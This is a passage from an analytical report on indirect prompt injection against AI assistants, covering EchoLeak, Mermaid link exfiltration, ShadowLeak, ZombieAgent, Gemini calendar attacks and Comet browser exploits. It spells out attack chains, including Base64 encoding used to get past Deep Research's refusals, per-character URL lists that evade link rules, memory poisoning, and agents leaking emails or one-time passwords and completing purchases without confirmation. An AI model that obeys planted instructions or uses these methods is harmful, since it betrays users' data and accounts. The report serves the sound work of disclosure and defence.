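Aim called the central weakness "LLM scope violation". Ravia defined it as instructions from an untrusted source making a model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was an email from outside the company, and the trusted data was the company's internal data.

Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is best classified as indirect prompt injection, but argues that defenders need narrower categories. He draws an analogy with buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. One type, the stack overflow, damages the part of memory where a program keeps track of its running functions. Engineers developed a specific defence against it called the stack canary, in which the program stores a known value there and stops if the value changes. Ravia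 thinks having a name for this type of overflow was extremely important to developing the defence.

Willison sees no need for the term. He describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and attributes the theft to the way models process all text as one stream.

The earlier cases support Willison, since the attacks on Slack AI and Bard both fit Ravia's definition. Almost any theft by indirect prompt injection fits it too, because the attacker who plants the text is after data they have no right to see. The term mainly leaves out attacks that steal nothing, such as one that falsifies a summary.

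Ravia's definition is more useful for designing defences. Unlike a classifier, a rule about scope would depend on where the text came from, which ordinary software can check before the text reaches the model. For example, if the input contains an email from outside the company, the software could leave out confidential internal files. Reddy and Gujral recommend controls of this kind, which resemble the rule about privileges that David C relayed.

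The drawback is that Tom could no longer ask Copilot to compare a supplier's emailed quote with his department's confidential budget. The stack canary analogy is also optimistic, because a program can check whether a stored number has changed, but nobody has an equally simple way to check which text in a model's input led to its answer. Aim was selling a product to stop scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to promote the category.

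### Five months to a repair

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that the team had spent about three months on reverse engineering. Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft rolled out a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. Microsoft completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its notice and Aim published its research on 11 June.

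Five months is a long time to fix a service that Microsoft can update centrally. The repair may have taken that long partly because Aim had reported several attack chains and had found flaws beyond the three in the main one.

Microsoft's public notice describes the flaw in one sentence and doesn't explain the repair. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They also mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some situations. Neither claim is based on a test of the repaired product. Those options would enforce something like Aim's rule about scope, but only for customers who turned them on.

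After the repair, the team that found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click vulnerabilities in Copilot in December 2026 under the name ReLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) is a separate flaw found by another firm, Varonis. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the victim has to click a link.

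Published severity scores for EchoLeak differ. Microsoft rated it 9.3, but the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, rated it 7.5, which counts as high rather than critical. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduce the ratings behind each figure. Both organisations agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the victim. They disagreed on two points:

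| Rating | Microsoft | US database |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

In CVSS, "scope" records whether a flaw in one component can harm something outside that component's security authority, which is unrelated to Aim's use of the word. "Integrity" records whether an attacker can alter data. In the standard formula, changing only the scope raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding a low loss of integrity raises it to 9.3. So the two organisations agreed about how easy the theft was and how much data it exposed. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that the attacker could alter data as well as read it.

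The 7.5 score is uncertain, because Enginsight's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 9.3 for both organisations. The database may have revised its score, or one of the sources may have copied it incorrectly.

Nobody has reported a victim. Microsoft told Fortune that Aim's report had let it deal with the problem "before our customers were impacted", and Aim wrote that it knew of no affected customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 14 June, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. These statements aren't fully independent, since Aim partly relied on Microsoft's word. But Microsoft was better placed than most vendors to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams server. In its statement to Fortune, Microsoft didn't say whether it had searched that server's logs.

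EchoLeak's main advance was that an ordinary question about parental leave was enough to trigger it. Ravia calls it the first zero-click attack. He says that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at hostile material, or strictly limited what the attacker could take. Reddy and Gujral go too far with the broader claim that it was the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in production. Aim's researchers tested the attack and helped to close the hole, and other researchers had already got data out of live products such as Bard and Slack AI.

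### The defences Microsoft described in July 2025

Microsoft described its defences against indirect prompt injection on 29 July 2025, seven weeks after EchoLeak became public. It didn't mention EchoLeak, but it covered the kinds of safeguard that Aim had bypassed. It distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

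One of the probabilistic defences, Spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. The developer's standing instructions then tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Microsoft describes three ways of marking it, applied here to an invented sentence, "Lunch is at noon":

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<< Lunch is at noon >>` |
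| Datamarking | `Lunch^is^at^noon` |
| Encoding | `Yhapu vf ng abba` |

Delimiting puts a marker at each end of the untrusted text. In practice the marker is random, which makes it hard for an attacker to fake the end of the text and continue as if they were the user. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code the model knows, in this case by moving every letter thirteen places along the alphabet.

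Datamarking and encoding may have an advantage because they change the text itself, given the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found. But a model has to decode the text to summarise it, and it can still follow an instruction it has decoded. Microsoft therefore classes Spotlighting as a way of lowering the odds that an injection succeeds.

Microsoft's injection classifier, Prompt Shields, is trained on known attacks in several languages, and Microsoft keeps updating it. The company acknowledges that detecting every injection with certainty is an unsolved research problem. It tested its defences in a public contest, LLMail-Inject, with more than 800 participants, and released over 370,000 of their prompts. The release should ease the shortage of training examples that Ravia complained about, although contest entries may not resemble what criminals write.

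Microsoft later added screening to the mail system itself. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that, from July 2026, Defender for Office 365 quarantines emails it classifies with high confidence as containing planted instructions. The feature is on by default for customers with certain licences. An email like Aim's would be hard for it to detect, since the researchers wrote theirs to look like ordinary office mail.

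Microsoft says it designs its products so that a successful injection does no harm, because some will get through. Its main example is the image-link leak that Rehberger reported, which it blocked with fixed rules. It says it also looks for variants of each reported flaw.

A deterministic defence guarantees only what its rule covers, and EchoLeak bypassed two such defences. The link filter reliably removed the links it recognised, but it didn't cover reference links, which are a standard part of Markdown. The CSP's list of permitted servers included one that would forward requests to anyone. Engineers using fixed rules still have to account for every link format and check every permitted server.

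Another defence is to require the user's approval. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Microsoft considers this very effective and accepts that it makes the product less convenient. Requiring approval to send emails wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot didn't ask the user's permission to show an image.

Companies can also limit what an attacker could steal by labelling sensitive files and setting policies that stop Copilot from summarising them. This would have reduced the damage from EchoLeak if the policies had worked, but they don't always. In early 2026, a fault led Copilot Chat to summarise emails labelled confidential.

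Two research projects that Microsoft described came closer to addressing the underlying problem. TaskTracker looks for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity, so an attacker can't defeat it just by choosing innocent-sounding words. FIDES applies information-flow control, a long-established method in which software records where data came from and restricts what can happen to it. It could enforce a rule like Ravia's, that an outside email must not direct the use of internal data. Microsoft did not say that Copilot used either project.

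### A login button drawn by Copilot

On 15 August 2025, seventeen days after Microsoft described its defences, security researcher Adam Logue reported another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It used Mermaid, a tool that turns a short written description into a flowchart or other diagram. Copilot could display Mermaid diagrams containing links in its answers.

Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* and other reports describe Logue's demonstration as follows:

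1. The victim asks Copilot to summarise an Excel spreadsheet from the attacker. White text on several of its sheets contains instructions.
2. The instructions change the task step by step until Copilot is no longer summarising the spreadsheet. It fetches the victim's recent emails instead.
3. Copilot converts the emails to hexadecimal, a notation that uses two characters for each ordinary letter or digit. The login code 482913 from Maria's inbox would become `343832393133`.
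4. Copilot draws a Mermaid diagram styled as a login button. The button links to the attacker's server, and the address includes the converted emails.
5. The victim clicks the button, and the browser sends the data.

According to CyberMaterial, a fake Microsoft 365 login screen appeared after the click, which suggested that the user had to sign in to see the summary. As with the false login link in the Slack AI attack, the request to log in came from an assistant that the victim already trusted.

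Logue's attack was weaker than EchoLeak because it needed a click. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) contrasts it with an earlier Mermaid flaw in Cursor, a programming tool, that could be exploited without a click. But Logue's attack could reach more of the mailbox than EchoLeak as Ravia described it, because it made Copilot fetch emails unrelated to the user's request.

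Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 8 September and had fixed it by 26 September, Cyber Security News reports. The fix came six weeks after Logue's report, much faster than the repair of EchoLeak. According to daily.dev, which summarises Logue's post, Microsoft removed the ability to interact with dynamic content in Mermaid diagrams. CyberMaterial says more specifically that it disabled their links. Users could still get a flowchart from Copilot, but clicking on it would no longer open a link.

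This is a good fix for the diagrams because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. The reports mention no change to the earlier step, in which text in a spreadsheet made Copilot search the mailbox. Rehberger had warned Microsoft about such searches in February 2024, and Logue could still use them eighteen months later.

Microsoft did not pay Logue a reward, because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the scope of its bounty programme at the time. Microsoft later published a bounty page for the product, with awards of up to $8,000 for a category it calls "inference manipulation".

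## Poisoned emails, invitations and documents against Gemini and ChatGPT, from July 2025

Google and OpenAI had the same problem as Microsoft. By mid-2025, Google's assistant, Gemini, could read its users' Gmail, calendars and files, all of which can contain text written by strangers. ChatGPT could read them too, through connectors.

### A false security warning in Gmail

Gmail users can press a button to have Gemini summarise an email. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described how an attacker could add a fake security warning to the summary. An outside researcher found the flaw, and Marco Figueroa wrote about it for 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward researchers who find flaws in AI models.

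The attacker writes a harmless-looking email and adds a paragraph in white or zero-size text, labelled as if it came from an administrator. The recipient sees only blank space where the paragraph is. When she asks Gemini for a summary, it follows the hidden instructions and ends the summary with a warning that someone has compromised her Gmail password and that she should call a phone number, which the attacker answers.

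No data leaves the mailbox during this attack. The victim gives away the secret herself, so blocking images or outside servers doesn't help. The email contains no link or attachment for a spam filter to examine. 0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity because an attacker could send the email in bulk but would still need each victim to act. Figueroa gives no success rate.

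0DIN dates the disclosure to 4 February 2025. It published the flaw on 10 July, when Figueroa wrote that the technique still worked. Google told SecurityWeek that it had seen no evidence of attackers using the technique, and described its defences in general terms without mentioning a specific fix.

Google had set out those defences four weeks earlier, in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Besides training its Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks, it had built five measures into the product:

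- Injection classifiers screen emails and files.
- Reminders placed around the content tell the model to keep to the user's task.
- Gemini does not display images from outside servers, and it removes links that Google considers suspicious.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- A notice tells the user when Google has blocked an attack.

Google pointed out that blocking external images would have stopped EchoLeak. But the false warning contained no image or link and did not require Gemini to take any risky action. The remaining defences against it were the reminders, which a model can fail to follow, and the classifiers, which Google was still rolling out.

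Figueroa recommended removing invisible text before the model receives it, and checking summaries for phone numbers and urgent warnings. Removing the text is straightforward and would have stopped this version, but an attacker could then put the same instructions in visible text among the legal notices at the bottom of a long email, where few people would read them.

Google has refused to fix a related weakness. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that a researcher made Gemini give people false information by using invisible characters, which could be placed in emails or calendar invitations. Google regards this as social engineering rather than a security bug. That is partly fair, because the victim still has to believe the false information and act on it. However, people often spot a phishing email because the sender looks wrong, and here the message comes from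 Google's own assistant. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* raises the more serious possibility that hidden text could make an AI agent take data from the inbox.

### ShadowLeak sends data from OpenAI's own servers

Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025, works on its own for five to thirty minutes and then delivers a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how two of the security firm's researchers, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly, used a single email to make Deep Research send personal data to a server they controlled.

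1. The attacker sends an email about a staff restructuring. Its text, which can be invisible, directs the assistant to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox and look them up on what appears to be a personnel website. The website is the attacker's server.
2. The inbox also holds a genuine email containing the name and address.
3. The user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee.
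4. Deep Research reads both emails, adds the personal details to the attacker's web address and opens it with its own browsing tool. It doesn't ask permission, and nothing appears on the user's screen.

The researchers needed several attempts. Deep Research detected a plain request to send data out and refused it. It also refused when the email claimed that the user had asked for this. When the researchers got it to try the attacker's address, it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. But it displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers work out what was stopping the attack.

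They told it which tool to use and to keep trying if a request failed. It then opened the address some of the time, but often left out the personal details. They solved this by telling it to convert the details to Base64 first, claiming this would protect the details. Base64 is a standard way of rewriting data using 64 characters, and anyone can reverse it. For example, "Maria" becomes `TWFyaWE=`. According to Radware, the software carrying out the request received only what looked like a harmless string of characters.

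Radware reports that the final version worked every time, but doesn't say how many times it ran the test. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email with the same wording as one Radware had published, and gives a success rate of 50 percent for the same user request. The two figures may describe different emails, because Radware had sent OpenAI an improved version a day after its first report.

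Companies monitor for stolen data in places they control, such as employees' computers and the gateway between the office network and the internet. This monitoring can detect an image-link leak because the victim's browser contacts the attacker's server. Deep Research, however, runs on OpenAI's servers, and it fetched the emails from Google and opened the attacker's address from there. The employee's computer only sent the question and received the report. The stolen data never crossed the company's network, so the company's monitoring could not inspect it. A content security policy would not have prevented the leak either.

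Radware contrasts this with earlier leaks such as EchoLeak, which depended on the user's screen displaying something. But in Rehberger's 2023 attack on ChatGPT plugins, WebPilot had already fetched the attacker's address without using the victim's browser. OpenAI had since begun checking the addresses of images shown in the chat window, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open.

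Radware recommended monitoring whether an agent's actions match what its user asked for, and was recruiting companies to test its own product for protecting agents. It expected the attack to work through other connectors, such as Outlook and Google Drive, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

The researchers reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them, and confirmed the fix on 3 September.

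### ZombieAgent gets round the fix

After OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as it had received it, so an email could no longer make it add a name or a login code to the address. On 26 September, a little over three weeks after OpenAI confirmed the fix, Babo reported a way round the new rule.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that the attacker's email supplies a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spells out the secret by opening the right ones. Radware added a number to each address to show the character's position, so that the attacker could put the requests in order. Here is how it would work for Maria's login code, 482913, counting positions from zero:

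| Digit | Position | Address opened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | `example.com/40` |
| 8 | 1 | `example.com/81` |
| 2 | 2 | `example.com/22` |
| 9 | 3 | `example.com/93` |
| 1 | 4 | `example.com/14` |
| 3 | 5 | `example.com/35` |

The attacker sorts the six requests by their last digit to read the code. If the text can contain letters as well as digits, each position needs 36 addresses, so a block of ten characters needs 360.

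ChatGPT never changed an address, so it followed OpenAI's rule. The rule prevented ChatGPT from writing a secret into an address, but ChatGPT could still reveal the secret by choosing which addresses to open. Rehberger had used images to send the word "hi" out of ChatGPT in much the same way in December 2023.

Radware also showed how the attack could spread. The email made ChatGPT collect other people's addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which automatically emailed the same attack to each address.

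Bugcrowd, the company that receives flaw reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on 30 September, but OpenAI didn't fix it until 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT will now open a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user has typed it into the chat. An address an attacker has just invented would not be in the index.

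OpenAI said in January 2026 that if an address is missing from its index, ChatGPT either looks for another website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. In March, the company called this safeguard Safe Url and said it also covers Deep Research and its browser, Atlas.

OpenAI doesn't expect injection classifiers to catch emails like Radware's. It argues that recognising such an email is as hard as recognising a lie, and that the classifier often lacks the necessary context. The EchoLeak email, which got past Microsoft's classifier, supports this. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because ChatGPT refuses to follow them, but gives no figures.

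Rehberger considered the index a significant improvement. He warned in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that small amounts of information could still leak through ChatGPT's choice of which public pages to open. OpenAI also acknowledges this limitation. He suggested preventing ChatGPT from opening the same address twice in one session, though he had not checked whether OpenAI already did this. He also worried that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the check and would leave it out of new features, as had happened with the 2023 check on images in the iPhone app.

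### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

Google Calendar can add an invitation to someone's calendar before they reply, though whether it does so for invitations from strangers depends on their settings. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions in invitation titles and waited for the user to ask Gemini about upcoming events.

Gemini had a safeguard against this. A coordinating model divides the work among separate agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home (which controls household devices) and other services. Only the coordinator can start an agent, and it receives only that agent's output. So a hostile event title should not have been able to make the Calendar agent operate the heating.

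The researchers got past this by delaying the attack. In the title, they instructed Gemini to act when the user next said something like "thanks". When the user asked about the week's events, the Calendar agent passed the title to the coordinator as part of its answer. When the user then thanked Gemini, the coordinator started the Google Home agent. In filmed demonstrations, this switched on a boiler, turned on lights and opened a window in a flat.

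Brodt and colleagues explain that the delay defeats a design in which an assistant plans its actions before reading outside material and cannot change the plan afterwards. When the user sends another message, the assistant makes a new plan, and by then the hostile text is already in the conversation.

On Android phones, Gemini can also open other apps. One invitation made it join a Zoom meeting and stream video of the user. Another made it open a web page, which revealed the phone's approximate location to the page's owner. The researchers used the same method to extract the titles of six meetings and the subject line of an email.

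They rated fourteen scenarios:

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, controlling the lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Nassi and colleagues did not demonstrate all fourteen attacks themselves. They relied on someone else's earlier work for disinformation, and they describe the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft attack.

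The ratings combine the worst harm an attack could do with a score for how likely it is. The score is the average of six numbers from 0 to 3, which cover the attacker's equipment, skill, opportunity, knowledge of the victim and preparation time, and what the victim has to do. The window attack needs a laptop, a computer science graduate's skills and the victim's email address. Its six numbers are 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The score measures how easy the attack is, but leaves out how many people would want to try it and how few homes have windows that Gemini can open.

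Nassi and colleagues also estimated the combined effect of five countermeasures. One is to ask the user before acting on outside material. Another is to compare what Gemini would do with and without that material, and to ask the user if the results differ. The researchers assumed that an attacker would then need a doctorate-level understanding of AI, a cluster of powerful processors and several months. This lowers the score to 1.17, which is "unlikely", and the critical risks become medium. The estimate was based on judgment rather than a test. Because "unlikely" ends at 1.2, one more point on any of the six numbers would put the worst attacks back at high risk.

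The researchers told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In June it said it had rolled out more confirmation requests, stricter handling of links and better injection classifiers to all users. Google had tested these measures internally. In a statement, it thanked the researchers but called their techniques "theoretical", although they had sent it videos of the attacks working.

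In January 2026 the security firm Miggo published another attack that used a calendar invitation. The event's description contained instructions in plain language that did not look suspicious. TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* explains that nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on a certain day. Gemini then summarised the victim's meetings, including private ones, and wrote the summary into a new calendar event.

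The data left through the calendar, so the attacker did not need an image, a link or a server, and Google's measures against suspicious links did not apply. The attack worked only where the attacker could see the new event, which SiliconANGLE (2026) says some companies' configurations allowed. Google's published example of an action needing confirmation was deleting an event, but Gemini created this event without any involvement from the user, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

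The instructions also escaped detection because each looked reasonable, since people do ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events. SiliconANGLE reports that Google confirmed the flaw and has since dealt with it. The attack suggests that Nassi and colleagues overestimated the effort a new attack would take, although Google's measures were not exactly the ones they had assumed. Researchers have also used calendar invitations against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

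### Shared files and false memories

By August 2025 a single file could do much more harm than the Google Doc that Rehberger had used against Bard. Michael Bargury's firm Zenity demonstrated an attack called AgentFlayer, in which one shared file led ChatGPT to the API keys in a victim's Google Drive. The file only had to contain instructions, because ChatGPT already had access to the Drive through its connector. Radware groups AgentFlayer with EchoLeak as an attack that got data out through content displayed on the user's screen, such as an image. A company's monitoring was therefore more likely to detect it than to detect ShadowLeak.

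Noma Security, the firm behind the Salesforce demonstration, disclosed GeminiJack that December, in which a document carried the hostile instructions to Gemini.

ZombieAgent also had a file-based version whose effects outlasted the conversation. OpenAI had anticipated that attackers might misuse ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores information about the user for later chats. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, it could not use its memory in the same chat or open an attacker's web address stored there.

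Radware found that ChatGPT could still do these things in the opposite order, reading its memory first and then using a connector. When the victim gave it the hostile file, ChatGPT stored two rules in its memory. The first was that whenever the user wrote a message, ChatGPT should find a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering, even in a new chat. The memory contained no web addresses because those were in the email.

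OpenAI's December rule about links stops data from leaving by this route, but it would not prevent attacks that cause harm without sending data out. Radware also changed a user's stored medical history, after which ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

### Instructions in a web server's log

When a browser requests a web page, it identifies itself to the server in a line called the User-Agent header. The visitor's software writes this line and can put any text in it. Servers commonly keep the line in a log, which engineers read when something goes wrong.

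Gemini Cloud Assist helps engineers run systems on Google Cloud and can summarise log entries. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how an attacker could put instructions in the User-Agent header of a web request, where they would stay in the log until an engineer asked Gemini for a summary.

For this, the attacker doesn't need the victim's email address, only a way to send requests to the victim's public server. A public website can't turn away strangers' requests the way a company can turn away their invitations, and logging those requests is normally good security practice. An odd log entry might even catch the engineer's attention and prompt them to ask for a summary.

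Tenable found another way to attack Gemini, through the victim's search history. An attacker could manipulate the browser to add a search that the victim had never made. Gemini's search personalisation model, which uses past searches to tailor its answers, would later treat that search as an instruction. Tenable also found a flaw in Gemini's browsing that allowed data to leak despite Google's earlier blocks.

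The false search would be hard to stop with defences that depend on where text came from, such as the rule that Ravia's idea of scope implies. Software can mark an email from outside the company as untrusted, but it would reasonably treat a person's search history as their own words.

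## Browser assistants act on web pages, August to December 2025

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched the Comet browser on 9 July 2025. Its built-in assistant reads the open page, as Bing Chat did in 2023, but can also open other pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the accounts the user is logged in to. At first Perplexity offered Comet only to subscribers on a $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list. By the time Comet became free on 2 October, researchers had shown that a Reddit comment or a link could make the assistant act against the user's interests. These attacks and later ones on rival browsers were demonstrations, and none of the researchers reported a victim.

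### Why keeping sites apart no longer helps

Under a browser's same-origin policy, a program sent by a website may normally read data only from its own origin, which is the combination of protocol, server name and port number in a web address. If Maria has a forum open in one tab and her mailbox in another, the forum's program can read the forum's pages but not her mailbox, even if a criminal wrote it. A site can grant exceptions through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), in which its server names other origins that may read its replies.

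The policy restricts programs but not users. Maria can copy a sentence from an email and paste it into the forum, and the browser treats this as intentional. The policy doesn't restrict a browser assistant either, so it can open her mailbox with her login, read a message and type it into the forum. Text on the forum that takes control of the assistant can therefore use it to read her email, which the policy stops a program on the forum from doing. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, call the same-origin policy and CORS "effectively useless" against this kind of attack.

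A browser assistant can leak anything its user can see while logged in, including bank accounts, medical records and an employer's internal sites, whereas an email copilot can leak the mailbox and whatever its connectors reach. The browser assistant also has many more ways to send data out, because it can use any site where the user can post a message. Microsoft could list the servers from which Copilot's page loaded images, but nobody can list every web page that accepts text.

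### An audit before the launch

Perplexity knew about the problem before it released Comet. It had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser in April 2025. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five exploits in which the user asked for a summary of a hostile page and Comet sent the user's Gmail messages to a server the auditors controlled.

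In one exploit, the attacker wrote on the page that its text was stored in three parts at separate addresses, and that the assistant had to fetch and join them before summarising it. The first address redirected to Gmail. Comet opened it with the user's login, mistook the inbox for the missing text and sent it to the address that supposedly joined the parts. If a script on the page had requested the same address, the browser's same-origin policy would have stopped it from reading the reply.

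Other exploits disguised the attacker's instructions as a security check, a system message or a message from the user. One fake user message contained an apology for naming the wrong page, an instruction to visit another and permission to share personal information there. Comet treated the message as the user's own, an example of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues later measured inside models.

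Another exploit, a fake system warning, worked while it contained three typos the auditors had made. When they corrected the typos, Comet identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. This fits the idea that models learn to recognise familiar attacks but miss unfamiliar versions, though a single result is weak evidence.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Sixteen days after the launch, another company reported an attack that also began with a request for a summary.

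### A Reddit comment and a one-time password

That company was Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building a similar agent for its own assistant, Leo. Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found the flaw while comparing Leo with existing products. He and Shivan Kaul Sahib, Brave's vice president for privacy and security, published it on 20 August 2025. Their demonstration begins on Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post:

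1. The attacker posts a comment containing instructions and puts them behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
2. The user opens the page and clicks Comet's button for a summary. Comet sends part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model follows the hidden instructions.
3. Comet opens the user's account page on Perplexity's website and reads the email address there.
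4. Comet goes to `perplexity.ai.`, with a dot at the end, and starts to log in with that email address. Perplexity emails the user a one-time password, a code that works for a single login.
5. Comet opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
6. Comet replies to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code.

The attacker reads the reply and can take over the user's Perplexity account. The user does nothing after asking for the summary, so this is a zero-click attack.

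The dot in step 4 was needed to bring up a login page, because the user was already logged in to Perplexity at the usual address. In the internet's naming system, a final dot only marks the end of a complete name, and the addresses with and without it lead to the same server. But a browser compares names character by character and treats the two as different sites. It therefore doesn't send the cookie, a small piece of stored data that shows the user has logged in, and Perplexity's server returns the login page. The attack relied on the browser correctly keeping sites separate.

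The assistant posted the data in an ordinary Reddit reply. The attack used no image that a content security policy could block and no attacker's server that a monitoring system could detect. The attacker needed only a Reddit account, but anyone else reading the thread could have used the code first.

Many services send login codes or password resets by email, so an assistant that can request a code and then read it in Gmail could open other accounts in the same way. Those accounts may be worth more to a thief than a Perplexity account.

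### Was the flaw fixed?

The disclosure timeline shows two rounds of repair before publication and a setback afterwards:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave tested the fix and found it incomplete |
| 13 August | Brave tested again, and the flaw appeared to be patched |
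| 20 August | Brave published its findings |
| After publication | Brave found that similar attacks still worked and reported them again |

Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed," and that the company had worked directly with Brave to fix it, according to PPC Land. Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity’s Comet that risked sensitive user data* reports that Perplexity told CNET the same thing. But an update to Brave's post says Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here."

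Both statements could be accurate, because Perplexity was talking about one vulnerability and Brave about a kind of attack. The original comment may have stopped working while a reworded one still got through. Brave's claim is hard to check because it didn't describe its later test, and Brave benefits if people distrust Comet. But Brave had also reported that the August fix seemed to work, which it could have left out if it only wanted to damage a competitor. Its account also fits what happened after the April audit, when Perplexity believed it had closed the gaps.

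In *Agentic Browser Security*, Willison (2025) accepted that the fixes had failed but also criticised Brave. Brave had recommended that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from the page when they send both to the model. Willison objected that nobody had shown a convincing way to make a model keep the two apart. He strongly expected that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely, and pointed out that Brave was building a similar feature.

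His objection applies to only part of Brave's advice. Chaikin and Sahib also said that browsers should treat the model's output as potentially unsafe even after separating its inputs. They wanted the browser to check each proposed action against the user's request, ask before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and keep the agent apart from ordinary browsing. The last measure would have stopped the Reddit attack even if nobody recognised the hostile comment, because an assistant doesn't need access to Gmail to summarise a discussion. It would not protect a user who asks the agent to work with both a public website and their email.

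### Faint text in a screenshot

On 1 October, Brave reported that screenshots were another way to put instructions into Comet. Users could take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an image with faint light blue text on a yellow background. A person could barely see the text, but Comet extracted it and passed it to the model with the user's question. The model then followed the instructions in the text and could misuse the browser's tools.

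Software that removes hidden text from a page's code would miss these words, because they exist only as pixels. The researchers suspected that Comet used optical character recognition, which converts pictures of letters into text, but they couldn't confirm it because Comet's code isn't public.

Brave found that Fellou, another AI browser, had some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted input. When a user told it to go to a website, even without asking for a summary, Fellou sent the page's content to its model, and text on the page could override what the user wanted.

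Brave published both findings on 21 October without giving a date for either fix. The next day, Perplexity's security team wrote that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", as PPC Land reports. This was much more cautious than the company's August statement.

### Purchases and phishing

A browser assistant can also harm its user without any planted instructions. In *Scamlexity*, Guardio, a security firm that sells protection against scams, describes three tests it ran on Comet. Two of them relied on tricks that criminals have long used on people.

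In the first test, the researchers used Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions, to make a fake Walmart shop. They opened it in Comet and asked the assistant to buy an Apple Watch. It found the watch, put it in the basket, filled in the address and credit card details saved in the browser and completed the order without asking for confirmation.

Comet didn't complete the purchase every time. In some runs it treated the site as a possible scam and refused, and in others it asked the user to complete the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how many runs it did or how often each result occurred. The test began on the fake site, so in a real attack the user would first have had to fall for an advertisement or search result. But people sometimes notice a scam at the checkout, and they lose that chance when an assistant pays for them.

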